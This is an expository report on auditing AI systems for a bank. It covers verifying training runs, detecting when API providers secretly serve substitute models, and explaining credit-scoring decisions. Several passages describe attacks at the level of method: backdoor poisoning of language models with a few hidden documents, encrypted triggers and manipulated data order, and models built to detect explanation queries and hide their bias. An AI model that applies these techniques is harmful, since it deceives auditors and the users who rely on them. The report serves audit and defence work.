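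Liu and Sharma's own system records a fingerprint of the weights at every update and replays a random 1% of the updates. It slowed training by at most 19% on models of up to two billion parameters, and it almost always detected added data when there was enough for a known poisoning attack. However, they spread the added data evenly over the run, which makes it easier to catch. Checking 1% of updates has about a 95% chance of catching a developer who cheats in 300 separate updates, but only a 1% chance if all the added data goes into one update. It is unclear whether the effect of that single update would survive the rest of training.

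The practical version also relies on a scrambled checking program that runs on the trainer's own computer. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot forge the program's behaviour, which is a strong assumption if the trainer has skilled engineers and a motive to cheat.

Fine-tuning is easier to check because the runs are short. *ReplayAudit* (2026) describes a system for customers who pay someone else to fine-tune a model. The system replayed 2,100 training steps on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and every step matched the original run bit for bit. Making the arithmetic repeatable slowed the training steps by only 9–11%.

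A zero-knowledge proof of training cryptographically guarantees that the trainer followed the declared procedure, without revealing the data or the weights. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) rates training as substantially harder to prove than a single answer, because training is long and each step depends on the one before. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one step of LoRA fine-tuning takes two to four minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. If the same factor applied to OPEN-1B, proving its 28 days of training would take the same cluster about 76 years.

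*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this computation by proving the finished model's test score rather than its training. The developer first commits to the finished weights, so that it can't change them later. The auditor then chooses test texts, and the developer proves what score the committed weights achieve on them. The amount of computation no longer depends on the length of training. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the parts of the calculation that the prototype covers took 131 seconds to prove. This method could show a regulator that a secret model passes a test, for example on refusals, but it would reveal nothing about the training data.

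The remaining approach is to train on attested hardware. The chip signs a report on the code it loaded, and that code adds hashes of the training data and the resulting weights. Outsiders can compare these hashes with the published files. Closed models have no published files to compare, so Zingg and colleagues regard being publicly verifiable this way as an advantage of fully open models.

Attested training has become much faster, at least on one machine. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) reported that training on four protected GPUs took 8.68 times as long on average as without protection, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL, an old language model. Tuning cut the GPT-2-XL figure to about three times. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found a slowdown of only 10–13% for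 models of about 41 to 43 billion parameters on eight newer GPUs in 16-bit arithmetic. The two experiments used different hardware and split the work differently, so the improvement isn't all due to better chips.

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this business. They measured only speed and did not test whether the protection works or how much overhead attestation adds. They also used a single machine, but developers train large models on many machines. In their setup, the protection blocked the fast direct connection between GPUs in different machines.

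| Method | What it can show | Extra cost | Largest model in the tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact replay, as in OPEN-1B | Every replayed step followed the published recipe | Training about 5 times slower, or 6.7 with hashing | 1.6 billion parameters, full pretraining |
| Random replay of 1% of updates | The trainer probably did not add much undeclared data | Up to 19% slower | 2 billion |
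| Exact replay of fine-tuning | Every replayed step followed the record | 9–11% slower | 14 billion, 300 steps |
| Zero-knowledge proof of fine-tuning | Each proved step was correct for the committed data and weights | About 1,000 times the step itself | 13 billion |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a test result | The finished weights achieve the stated score | 131 seconds for a 512-token test, in part | 13 billion |
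| Attested hardware | The reported code turned the reported data into these weights | 10–13% slower | About 43 billion, one machine |

Judged on speed alone, attested hardware looks the most promising for large models, but the customer has to trust the chip makers instead of the developer. *OVIG* (2026) cites recent attacks on AI workloads in protected hardware and calls attestation an "important but incomplete" boundary. Asad and Grunseid's setup also depends on signatures from Intel and Nvidia, both American, so a European bank trying to rely less on American suppliers would only move that reliance to a different part of the chain.

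### What published data can reveal

If the bank accepts the developer's word that the model was trained on the published data, it can search that data for its customers' names and account numbers, which it could not do with the public summaries under the EU's AI Act. A publisher can search for its books, and anyone can check whether a benchmark's questions were in the training data. If they were, a high score may reflect memory more than ability.

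Ai2 also offers OLMoTrace, a tool that takes an answer from an Olmo model and finds long passages in the training data that match it word for word. If a bank's assistant built on Olmo quoted a fee that the bank has never charged, the tool might find the same sentence in another bank's price list. That would be a useful lead, but it wouldn't prove that the price list caused the answer, because the phrase may appear in many training documents. The tool also misses anything the model paraphrased, since it only searches for exact matches.

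To respect copyright and privacy, the developers of Switzerland's Apertus filtered out personal information and removed pages from websites that tell AI crawlers to stay away, including pages collected before the websites began doing so. They also trained the model with the "goldfish" objective, which skips some tokens in each passage so that the model is less likely to memorize it.

Outsiders can check the filters by searching the published data for material they should have removed. They can see the goldfish objective in the code, but, as Zingg and colleagues note about such measures in general, they have to trust that the developer used that code to train the model. They can test the result by giving the model the opening of a well-known text and seeing how much of the rest it reproduces. Filters miss some personal data, and the goldfish objective makes long quotations rarer but doesn't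 rule them out.

Openness also creates risks for the developer. A copyright holder who finds their book in published data has proof that would be much harder to get from a closed developer. Zingg and colleagues link the legal uncertainty to a decline in open training data. Some developers publish web addresses instead of the text, but pages can disappear, and whoever controls an address can change its content. Attackers can also use the data, for example to find languages that the safety training barely covers and write harmful requests in them.

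### Why reading the data is not enough

A search works only if the searcher knows what to look for. The training text for OPEN-1B comes from a collection of 332 million documents. One person spending ten seconds on each, without a break, would need about 105 years. Software is faster, but it still has to be able to recognise a malicious document.

In 2025, Souly and colleagues found that an attacker needs only a small number of poisoned documents to plant a backdoor in a model, and that this number stays nearly constant as models and their training data grow. A larger dataset therefore doesn't dilute the attack, and it gives the attacker more places to hide the documents. For example, 300 documents of 1,000 tokens each would make up about 0.000002% of the 15 trillion tokens used to train the first Apertus models.

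The documents may also look harmless. Zingg and colleagues cite attacks in which the harmful text never appears word for word in the data, and others that encrypt the hidden ability until the trigger arrives. Someone can also influence a model by choosing the order in which it sees ordinary documents. If an investigator finds poisoned documents, they may be unable to show who put them there, because the developer could have collected them from the web by accident.

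OPEN-1B's fixed order helps only partly here. An auditor can confirm that training followed the order the seed produces, but Gensyn chose the seed, and a malicious developer could privately try many seeds and keep one that suited it. Zingg and colleagues suggest that the developer first publish a hash of the whole dataset, and that a public source of random numbers then decide which documents to use and in what order. Gensyn's seed was 42, a very common choice among programmers, so there is no particular reason for suspicion.

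When a model is trained on text written by other models, as Apertus was, its training also depends on whoever developed those models. Their own training data may be secret, and the text they write can pass on traits that a reader would not necessarily notice.

### How much trust remains

Zingg and colleagues conclude that users of a fully open model still have to trust its developer to have produced the published weights from the published data and to have kept hidden backdoors out of that data.

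OPEN-1B answers the first point. If RepOps is sound and auditors replay every step and get matching hashes, the developer can't have trained on undeclared text. Zingg and colleagues accept that such verification works for a model of this size, but object that it is too slow for leading models and leaves too much of the work to the verifier. The figures support their objection. The 70-billion-parameter Apertus took well over a thousand times as much computation as OPEN-1B, and a public project could hardly pay for that five times over. Still, high expense is a weaker objection than impossibility, and the fine-tuning results suggest that repeatable training can sometimes cost far less.

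Donaghy and colleagues claim too much when they write that an audit lets people be "absolutely certain which biases may be present". It lets people be certain which documents the developer used, but to know the biases they would also have to understand how 400 billion tokens affect a model, and nobody can do that by reading them. Nor would the audit detect a backdoor in the published data, because the hashes would still match.

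The audit does put the evidence on record. If someone discovers strange behaviour in the model two years later, investigators will know that the cause lies somewhere in the published data, code or settings, and they can retrain from an earlier checkpoint without the documents they suspect. They could not begin such an investigation with most open-weight models. The record may also deter a developer from cheating, though Zingg and colleagues doubt that it deters much when the chance of detection is low.

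A verified history shows what went into a model but not how the model will behave. An assistant with a flawless training record could still tell a customer that her loan is certain to be approved. The bank therefore has to run the same tests on it as on any other model, and choosing a weak model for its history alone would be a mistake.

These methods are probably most useful to the bank when it hires a contractor to fine-tune an assistant on the bank's own examples. The bank knows what data it supplied, and the run is short. The 14-billion-parameter run in *ReplayAudit* had 300 steps of about 5.5 seconds each, so replaying all of it at that speed would take less than half an hour. The bank could therefore check every step instead of a sample, and establish whether the contractor had trained on any other data. It would still learn nothing about how the original developer made the weights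 that the contractor started from.

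## Checking that the model being served is the one approved

The bank approves its assistant after testing one set of weights with particular instructions and settings. If an outside provider runs the assistant, the bank specifies the model only by name in each request and cannot see which weights produce the reply. Its test results are useful only while the provider keeps using the tested weights.

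### How the served model can change

A provider may put a new version behind an old name. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, cite an early example from a 2023 study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, which tracked how ChatGPT's abilities shifted over time. A service can also change while the weights stay the same. Claude Fable 5, for example, returned in July 2026 under its old name but with a stricter safety classifier. The customer's own software can also switch models. An update to LLM, a command-line tool by the programmer Willison (2026), moved everyone who had not chosen a model from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5.6 Luna. The release notes announced this, but users who skipped them could have missed the switch.

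Providers also serve compressed (quantised) copies of a model. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists 37 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model) for two open-weight models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model APIs. Fifteen used 8-bit weights, eight used 4-bit weights, and ten had no stated precision. Most of these providers disclosed the precision, but a customer who orders a model by name alone could get any of the versions.

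Routing sends some requests to another model. Fable 5 does this openly with requests its classifier blocks. Cai and colleagues point out that a busy provider could do the same without telling users, to spread the load.

The clearest evidence of deception comes from "shadow APIs", third-party services that offer well-known models more cheaply or in places the official API does not serve. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered 83.82% of the questions in MedQA, a medical benchmark, through the official API, but only about 37% through the shadow APIs. Fingerprints of the outputs suggested that some of these services were running a different model. Customers who lose official access, as Anthropic's did in June, might be tempted to use such a service.

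### What a statistical test compares

For a prompt *x*, the approved model could write many different replies *y*, some more probable than others. Cai and colleagues call this distribution P_spec(y|x) and the distribution that the API really produces P_actual(y|x). The tester starts from the hypothesis that the provider is honest:

P_actual(y|x) = P_spec(y|x) for all prompts x

The alternative hypothesis is that the served model and the approved model behave differently on some prompts. A test can go wrong by flagging an honest provider (a false alarm) or by missing a substitution. Its power is the probability that it detects a substitution of a given size. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run every week, would falsely flag an honest provider two or three times a year on average.

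A provider that wants to save money without getting caught can substitute only a fraction ρ of the replies:

P_actual = (1 − ρ) · P_spec + ρ · P_alt

Here P_alt belongs to the cheaper model. With ρ = 10% and 200 requests, 20 replies will be substituted on average, and usually between 12 and 28. An employee who read all 200 replies might notice nothing, because a cheaper model can also explain an overdraft fee correctly and politely.

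The substitution can still matter a great deal. If the substitute writes 10% of replies and wrongly promises a loan in 2% of them, compared with 0.1% for the approved model, the overall rate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.29%. That is almost three times the rate the bank measured before it approved the assistant.

### Why honest providers fail simple tests

Even an honest provider's replies do not exactly follow the distribution the tester expects. The text changes with temperature (a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely tokens), default system instructions and penalties for repeating words. Providers often leave all of these undocumented. Hardware adds smaller differences through rounding, as it does in training. Anthropic serves Claude on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, according to a company video that Willison transcribed.

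These differences rule out the most obvious check, which is to have both the API and a local copy always pick the most likely token and compare the texts. Cai and colleagues tried this with two small open-weight models and 100 prompts. The texts from the API services never matched the local ones exactly.

Their other tests on text did little better, mainly because compressed models write so much like the originals. Classifiers trained to tell the replies of four models from those of their 8-bit versions had an accuracy between 48.7% and 51.7%, no better than guessing. In earlier research, the same kind of classifier had reached about 98% when the models came from different families. Asking a model its name revealed its family at best, and models usually followed a system instruction to claim another identity.

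Cai and colleagues also tried model equality testing, which measures how often samples from two sources have the same token in the same position. For a large model, its detection rate fell to about 5% when a fifth of the replies came from a compressed version. Its false-alarm rate was also 5%, so it was about as likely to flag an honest provider as one making this substitution.

Benchmarks have a similar problem. The original Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%. This small difference suggests that compression often does little harm on average, but an average over exam questions is poor evidence about rare failures, such as wrongly promising a loan. A provider can also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the approved model.

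Log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives each token, are a much stronger signal. To use them, the tester needs a copy of the claimed model and a provider that discloses them. Cai and colleagues compared 11 services in March 2025 and found that four, including Anthropic's, disclosed none. They concluded that no software method reliably caught a provider determined to cheat.

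### How API-TAIL works

API-TAIL, published in October 2026, gets further with text alone. Mei and colleagues noticed that honest settings tend to shift all of a provider's replies together, whereas partial substitution adds individual replies that remain odd. The tester needs the claimed model's weights and follows these steps:

1. Send 200 ordinary prompts to the API and keep one reply to each.
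2. Run each reply through a local copy of the claimed model and record the surprisal of every token, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it.
3. Calculate a score for each reply: z = (total surprisal − expected surprisal) ÷ √(variance of the surprisal). The local model's own probabilities supply the expected value and the variance.
4. Repeat this for temperatures from 0.30 to 1.80, and keep the one at which the scores of the whole batch add up to nearly zero.
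5. Count the replies that still score above 3, and flag the provider if there are more than a set threshold.

For example, a reply might have an expected surprisal of 120 and a variance of 64. If its actual surprisal is 150, then z = (150 − 120) ÷ √64 = 3.75, and it counts as odd.

To set the threshold, Mei and colleagues generated honest replies under 16 to 19 configurations, including different temperatures, penalties and compressed weights. For each configuration, they found the number of odd replies that 95% of simulated honest audits did not exceed, and used the highest of these numbers. The thresholds ranged from five to eight odd replies in 200. If the scores followed a normal distribution, an honest batch would contain about 0.3, so most of this allowance accommodates unusual but legitimate settings.

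They tested the method on 26 endpoints that they considered honest, serving either Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it. In total they collected 143,955 responses. The false-alarm rate was at most 0.069 for any endpoint and close to zero for most. With 10% substitution and 200 requests, power was at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 settings. The three misses all involved Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the claimed model:

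| Substitute for Qwen3.8-27B | Detected, replies of up to 30 tokens | Detected, replies of up to 400 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller sibling | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a sibling of different design | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B from another provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B from the developer's platform | 42% | 0% |

Sending 400 requests raised the detection rate from 33% to 62% in one case and from 69% to 93% in another, but did not improve it in the last case. Even when a quarter of the long replies came from the developer's version of the old model, the test detected this at most 7% of the time. The method is therefore weakest against a provider that never upgraded or that went back to the previous version without saying so.

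It also mostly misses compression. Endpoints with 4-bit weights passed nearly every audit of short replies, and for Qwen they passed the long ones too. This is partly by design, because the configurations treated as honest included compressed weights. A bank that has approved only the 16-bit version would have to exclude those and reset the threshold, which might cause more false alarms.

Mei and colleagues themselves mixed in the substituted replies, so they did not catch a real provider cheating. They also judged the 26 endpoints honest from documentation and a short test of the temperature setting, so an endpoint that substituted replies at a rate too low to detect would have counted as an honest provider that passed. Still, the audit costs less than $0.16 in API charges and takes two to eight minutes on one GPU, so a bank that rents a host for an open-weight model could afford to run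 it every day.

A bank that uses a closed model doesn't have the weights it needs to run the test. It can only compare new replies with ones it saved when it approved the model, and if they differ, it can't tell why from the comparison alone.

More can be checked if the provider cooperates. In *TOPLOC* (2025), the provider stores a fingerprint of the model's internal activations, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, and a checker who has the weights recalculates the activations and compares them with the fingerprint. In the published tests, this method detected every change of model, prompt or precision, with no false alarms. For a closed model, the checker would have to be an auditor whom the developer trusts with the weights.

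*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that gives nobody access to the weights during an audit. An auditor first trains a small add-on for each model that makes the model's reasoning summaries favour a secret set of words, and later counts those words. This authenticates only the summary, so a provider could have the approved model write the summary and a cheaper one write the answer.

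### Hardware attestation

With attestation, the customer gets a signed report on what the provider's machine is running and no longer has to infer the model from its text. Cai and colleagues describe how to build such a service:

1. The processor starts a confidential virtual machine, a section of memory that the provider's other software cannot read or alter. A suitable GPU extends this protection to its own memory.
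2. As the machine starts up, the hardware computes hashes of the operating system's core and start-up files. One of those files contains a program that checks the rest of the disk, including the software that runs the model.
3. The serving software computes the hash of the weights before it loads them.
4. The software generates a pair of encryption keys. The public key identifies this particular machine to customers.
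5. The chip signs a report containing the hashes from start-up, using a key that the manufacturer has certified.
6. The customer checks the signature, compares the hashes with those of the published software, and encrypts its requests so that only the machine in the report can read them.

The last step prevents the provider from showing the bank a report from one machine and sending the bank's requests to another. The serving software has to be open source, because a program's hash is useful only if someone has read the program. Anyone can calculate the expected hash for an open-weight model. The model can also stay secret, in which case the bank can at least confirm that the hash is the same as when it approved the assistant, which may be enough for its purposes.

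Attestation slows a model only slightly. Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one Nvidia H100 and found that total output fell by about 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15% with a single request.

As with attested training, the bank has to trust the chip makers instead of the provider. According to Song (2026) in *FlashProve-Next*, this means trusting the manufacturer's master keys, its firmware, and the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from traces such as timing. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* quotes an Nvidia document that excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the H100's guarantee. This is a problem for the bank because the provider it wants to check may have the machine in its own building.

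Availability is another obstacle. Song writes that this kind of attestation does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, both of which serve Claude. Anthropic has worked with the security company Pattern Labs on servers that can read users' data only after they are verified as trustworthy. The design, published in June 2025, was an early sketch, and one of its main purposes was to protect Anthropic's weights from theft.

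### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof removes the chip maker from the list of companies to trust. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights. After answering a request, it proves that

y = F(W, x, r)

where *y* is the reply, *F* the model's calculation, *W* the committed weights, *x* the prompt and *r* the random seed for choosing tokens. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the customer learns that the equation holds but nothing about *W*.

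To make the proof, the provider writes the whole calculation as equations between polynomials and shows that they hold at randomly chosen points. Two different polynomials of degree 100, for example, can agree at no more than 100 points, so a false equation between them would almost certainly fail at a point drawn from about 2¹²⁴ numbers. A hash of the proof so far determines each point, so the provider cannot choose the points itself, and the customer can check the proof later without the weights.

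Until recently, these proofs were far too slow to be practical. In early 2025, *TOPLOC* put the time needed to prove one 2,000-token reply at about 23 days. The largest system so far is FlashProve, which Anthropic and outside cryptographers released in November 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) lists, as one reason to want such proofs, the risk that a routing service secretly substitutes a different model. FlashProve proves outputs of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them to compute each token. According to Song, proving takes 71 to 93 times as long as ordinary serving software takes to process the same prompt.

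*Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which describes a competing system, sets out FlashProve's limits. FlashProve proves windows of up to 1,024 tokens, and each proof is about 18.8 megabytes. By default, a proof covers only the most likely token to follow the window. An optional mode checks every token of a stored reply, but less strictly. FlashProve does not check random sampling, and a reply that the provider has cut short still passes.

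Sable covers the whole reply, including the sampling and the point where the text stops. Proving 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B on one GPU took 92.5 seconds, 41 to 50 times as long as computing them, and cost about 6.4 cents. Each proof is about 135 megabytes. But the proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal the weights, so for now the system suits only open-weight models.

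Both systems generate proofs for a whole-number version of the model, which avoids the rounding differences between chips. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B and the 16-bit original have the same most likely next token at only 86.3% of positions. A provider that uses Sable therefore has to serve the whole-number version, and the bank has to test and approve it as a separate model.

Song proposes checking random samples of the model's ordinary calculation, so that providers would not have to change the model they serve. At the default settings, though, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. Song's complete proof took 450 seconds for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

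Sampling whole replies may be a better way to save money. The bank would pick replies at random after receiving them and request a proof for each one it picked. If a provider used a different model for 10% of replies, it would have a 99% chance of failing at least one of 44 such requests. The 44 proofs would cost under $3 in total at Sable's price. The provider would have to agree to this arrangement and serve Sable's version of the model.

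### Version pinning and running the weights oneself

Most customers of a closed model will have to rely on the provider's word that it is serving the approved version. With version pinning, the customer specifies an exact version of the model and the provider promises not to replace it for an agreed period. A pinned name alone is not enough, as the new classifier on Fable 5 showed. The bank's contract should also cover the precision of the weights, the provider's own system instructions, its filters and any routing to other models. It should require notice before any of these changes, so that the bank can test the new version before it reaches customers.

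Pinning gives the bank grounds for a complaint but does not help it detect a breach. It also ends when the provider retires the version, and no contract would have kept Fable 5 running in June. But pinning is the only option here that a bank can ask for without special hardware, cryptography or access to the weights.

| Method | What the bank can establish | Whom or what it must trust | Extra cost |
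| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| API-TAIL | The replies are probably not a mixture with a clearly different model | Its own copy of the weights | Under $0.16 and a few GPU-minutes per audit |
| Attestation | The machine runs the named software and weights | Chip makers, and nobody tampering with the machine | About 3% of output under load |
| Cryptographic proof | A particular output came from the committed weights | The mathematics and the checking program | 41 to 93 times the computation, depending on the system |
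| Version pinning | The provider has promised not to change the model | The provider | Negotiation, and new tests when the version ends |
| Running the weights itself | Which file is in use, from its hash | Its own staff and machines | Hardware and people to run it |

The bank can check the model most directly by running the weights itself. This requires neither statistics nor signed reports, but it is possible only with open weights. If the bank rents a host to run them, it again has to check what the provider is serving, although it has the weights it needs for API-TAIL and can look for a host that offers attestation.

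When a bank runs its own model, its staff can make the same kinds of changes it feared from a provider. An engineer who loads a 4-bit copy to free up memory, or updates the serving software, has replaced part of what the bank approved, perhaps without telling the people who approved it. The serving software should therefore check the hash of the weights every time it starts and run only weights on the approved list.

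## Explaining one decision of a scoring model

Even with full control of its loan-scoring model, the bank can struggle to tell an applicant why it refused her. The explanation she needs depends on what she wants to do with it. She may accept the refusal and want to know what to change before she applies again, which researchers call recourse. Or she may think the bank made a mistake and want to contest the refusal. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines contestability as giving people information they can use "as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked". The bank's own staff also need explanations, for example to find out whether the model relies on a proxy for ethnicity.

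### What the bank must tell her

In the leading European case, an Austrian phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was in fact good. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, by not giving her "meaningful information about the logic involved". Another court then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what the company had to do in practice.

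In February 2025, the CJEU ruled that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person assessed can understand which of her data it used and how (*Automated credit assessment*, press release, 2025). Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because most people could not make sense of it. The court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

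A company cannot withhold information just because it is a trade secret. It has to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. National law cannot automatically exclude access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

Companies that sell credit scores cannot always pass this duty on to the lender. In a 2023 case on the German agency SCHUFA, the CJEU held that a score is itself an automated decision if it plays a determining role in the lender's decision (SmarterArticles, *The Hollow Explanation*, 2026).

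The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026, also covers credit decisions that only partly involve it. A bank whose employees sign off every refusal would still owe an applicant a clear explanation if she asked for one. She can also put her own view to a person at the bank and request a review.

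Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*. The right covers decisions that are based on the output of certain high-risk systems and have legal or similarly significant effects. Under the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules that classify credit scoring as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027. A credit applicant probably cannot rely on Article 86 before then.

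She may not need Article 86 anyway, because it does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. Górski (2026) concludes in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* that the Consumer Credit Directive therefore replaces it for credit scoring. Article 86 could still matter for mortgages, which the directive does not cover.

US law grants no general right to an explanation, but it requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used to tell lenders that a model's complexity did not excuse them from giving these reasons. The bureau withdrew that guidance in May 2025, but the duty remains in the statute.

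These laws leave the bank to choose a method. The main candidates give noticeably different accounts of the same refusal.

### Dividing the refusal among its causes

Suppose the model turns each application into a refusal probability, and the bank refuses at 0.50 or above. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that only debt and credit history matter:

| | Long credit history | Short credit history |
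| --- | --- | --- |
| Low debt | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| High debt | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The applicant has high debt and a short history, so her score is 0.80. If the bank compares her with someone who has neither problem, it has to explain why her score is 0.50 higher.

It could start from the baseline of 0.30 and change one thing at a time. If it changes debt first, debt adds 0.20 and history then adds 0.30. If it changes history first, history adds only 0.10 and debt then adds 0.40. The order greatly affects how much each one adds, and there is no good reason to prefer either order.

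The Shapley value deals with this by averaging over every order. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide the winnings of a group among its members. For an input *i*, its share is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here *n* is the number of inputs and *S* is a set of inputs that does not include *i*. The sum runs over every such set. The term v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in *S* have the applicant's values and the rest have the baseline's. The fraction with factorials is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*. With two inputs it is always ½, so

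debt: ½ · (0.50 − 0.30) + ½ · (0.80 − 0.40) = 0.30

history: ½ · (0.40 − 0.30) + ½ · (0.80 − 0.50) = 0.20

The shares add up to the rise of 0.50. An input that never affects the output gets nothing, and two inputs with identical effects get equal shares. If the bank averages the outputs of two models, the shares average in the same way. Shapley proved that no other way of dividing the total has all these properties.

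The computation needed grows quickly with the number of inputs. Twenty inputs have just over a million combinations, so SHAP, a popular set of methods that Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, usually estimates the shares from a sample. For some models, such as decision trees, it can calculate the shares exactly and quickly.

The shares also depend on the baseline. If the bank compares the applicant with a typical young customer, who has low debt and a short history, the starting point is 0.40, and debt receives the whole rise of 0.40. History receives nothing because both people have a short history. If the bank compares her with a typical applicant for a debt consolidation loan, who has high debt and a long history, history receives 0.30 and debt receives nothing.

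SHAP often averages over many baselines. With an even mixture of the original baseline and the young customer, debt would receive 0.35 and history 0.10. All of these attributions are correct for the same model and refusal. A letter that attributes "60% of the decision" to debt therefore means almost nothing unless it also describes the baseline.

### What would have changed the decision

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the application that would have led to approval. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell popularised the idea in a 2018 law review article, and it closely matches the CJEU's suggestion about variations in a person's data. If *x* is the application, *f* the model and *d* a measure of distance, the bank looks for the application *x′* that

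minimises d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) < 0.50

In the example, reducing the applicant's debt lowers her score to 0.40, so the bank would approve the loan. A longer credit history alone would lower it only to 0.50, which is still a refusal, even though history had a Shapley share of 0.20.

Unlike the Shapley shares, this answer depends on the threshold. Either change would be enough if the bank refused only at 0.60 or above, but she would need both if it refused at 0.35 or above.

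Real debt is an amount, so the bank would write, for example, "we would have approved this loan if your debts had been below €9,000". Several such statements are usually true, and to find the one with the smallest change, the bank has to decide how many euros of debt count as much as one more year of credit history. The smallest change may also be one the applicant can't make. In Górski's example, the bank tells a 55-year-old that it would have approved an applicant aged 50 or under, which could help her bring a discrimination claim but doesn't give her anything she can change. For recourse, the bank would search only among changes she could make, such as cancelling a credit card.

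A counterfactual also does not guarantee a different decision later. By the time she has paid off her debt, the bank may have retrained the model, or she may have spent the savings that counted in her favour.

### Using a model that people can read

The bank could avoid much of this by choosing a model whose calculation people can follow. The four figures in the example fit one line:

refusal probability = 0.30 + 0.20 (if debt is high) + 0.10 (if history is short) + 0.20 (if both)

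The last term shows that high debt and a short history are worse together than the sum of their separate effects. The Shapley method split this extra 0.20 equally between the two, so it can't be seen in the shares.

A real scorecard might have 15 inputs and a table of points for each. People with some training can also read a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. According to Górski, banks often prefer simple models because their staff find them easier to work with. Large neural networks and combinations of hundreds of decision trees are much harder to follow, even for the people who built them.

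| Method | Account of the refusal | Access needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley values | Debt 0.30 and history 0.20, compared with someone who has neither problem | Queries with chosen inputs, and data for the baseline |
| Counterfactual | With low debt, the bank would have approved the loan | Queries with chosen inputs, and the threshold |
| Readable model | The whole calculation, line by line | The model itself |

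The first two methods work with black-box access, although some versions run faster with access to the weights. A bank that buys its scores from an agency could use these methods only if the agency let it submit invented applicants. The applicant has no such access and must rely on whatever explanation the bank sends her.

### When methods disagree

Shapley values and counterfactuals differ because they measure different things. It is more worrying when two methods that are both meant to rank the inputs by importance rank them differently.

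One common alternative to SHAP is LIME, which scores variations of the application, fits a simple model to the results and reports that model's coefficients. Variations closer to the original get more weight. In the example, suppose the applicant's own case counts fully, the cases that differ in one respect count half, and the case that differs in both counts a quarter. The coefficients are then 0.33 for debt and 0.23 for history. With equal weights for all four cases, they would be 0.30 and 0.20, the same as the Shapley values. The difference comes from the choice of weights, not from an error, and the applicant will never hear about that choice.

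With more inputs, their order of importance can change too. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) compared several explanation methods on data that included credit applications. The methods often disagreed about which inputs mattered most, and sometimes about whether an input had counted for or against the person. Most of the 25 data scientists they interviewed had seen such disagreements at work and had no agreed way to resolve them.

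A single method can also give inconsistent explanations. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) cites experiments by Alvarez Melis and Jaakkola in which tiny changes to an input greatly altered the explanation, even though the prediction stayed the same. Two nearly identical applicants could thus receive different reasons for the same refusal. The paper considers this an unavoidable result of approximating a complex model with a simpler one, and argues that such an explanation is worse than none. That seems too strong, because the problem depends heavily on the model. If the model is smooth and simple, small changes in the application produce small changes in the explanation.

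A provider can also make an unfair model look fair. LIME and some versions of SHAP query the model with artificial applications, and Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built models that detected these and scored them without the bias they applied to real ones.

### What attribution cannot establish

Some limits remain however carefully the bank chooses its settings. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) examines methods whose shares add up to the total and combine across models as Shapley values do. It proves that, for sufficiently flexible models, such methods can do no better than random guessing at some simple questions, such as whether a small increase in an input would raise or lower the output.

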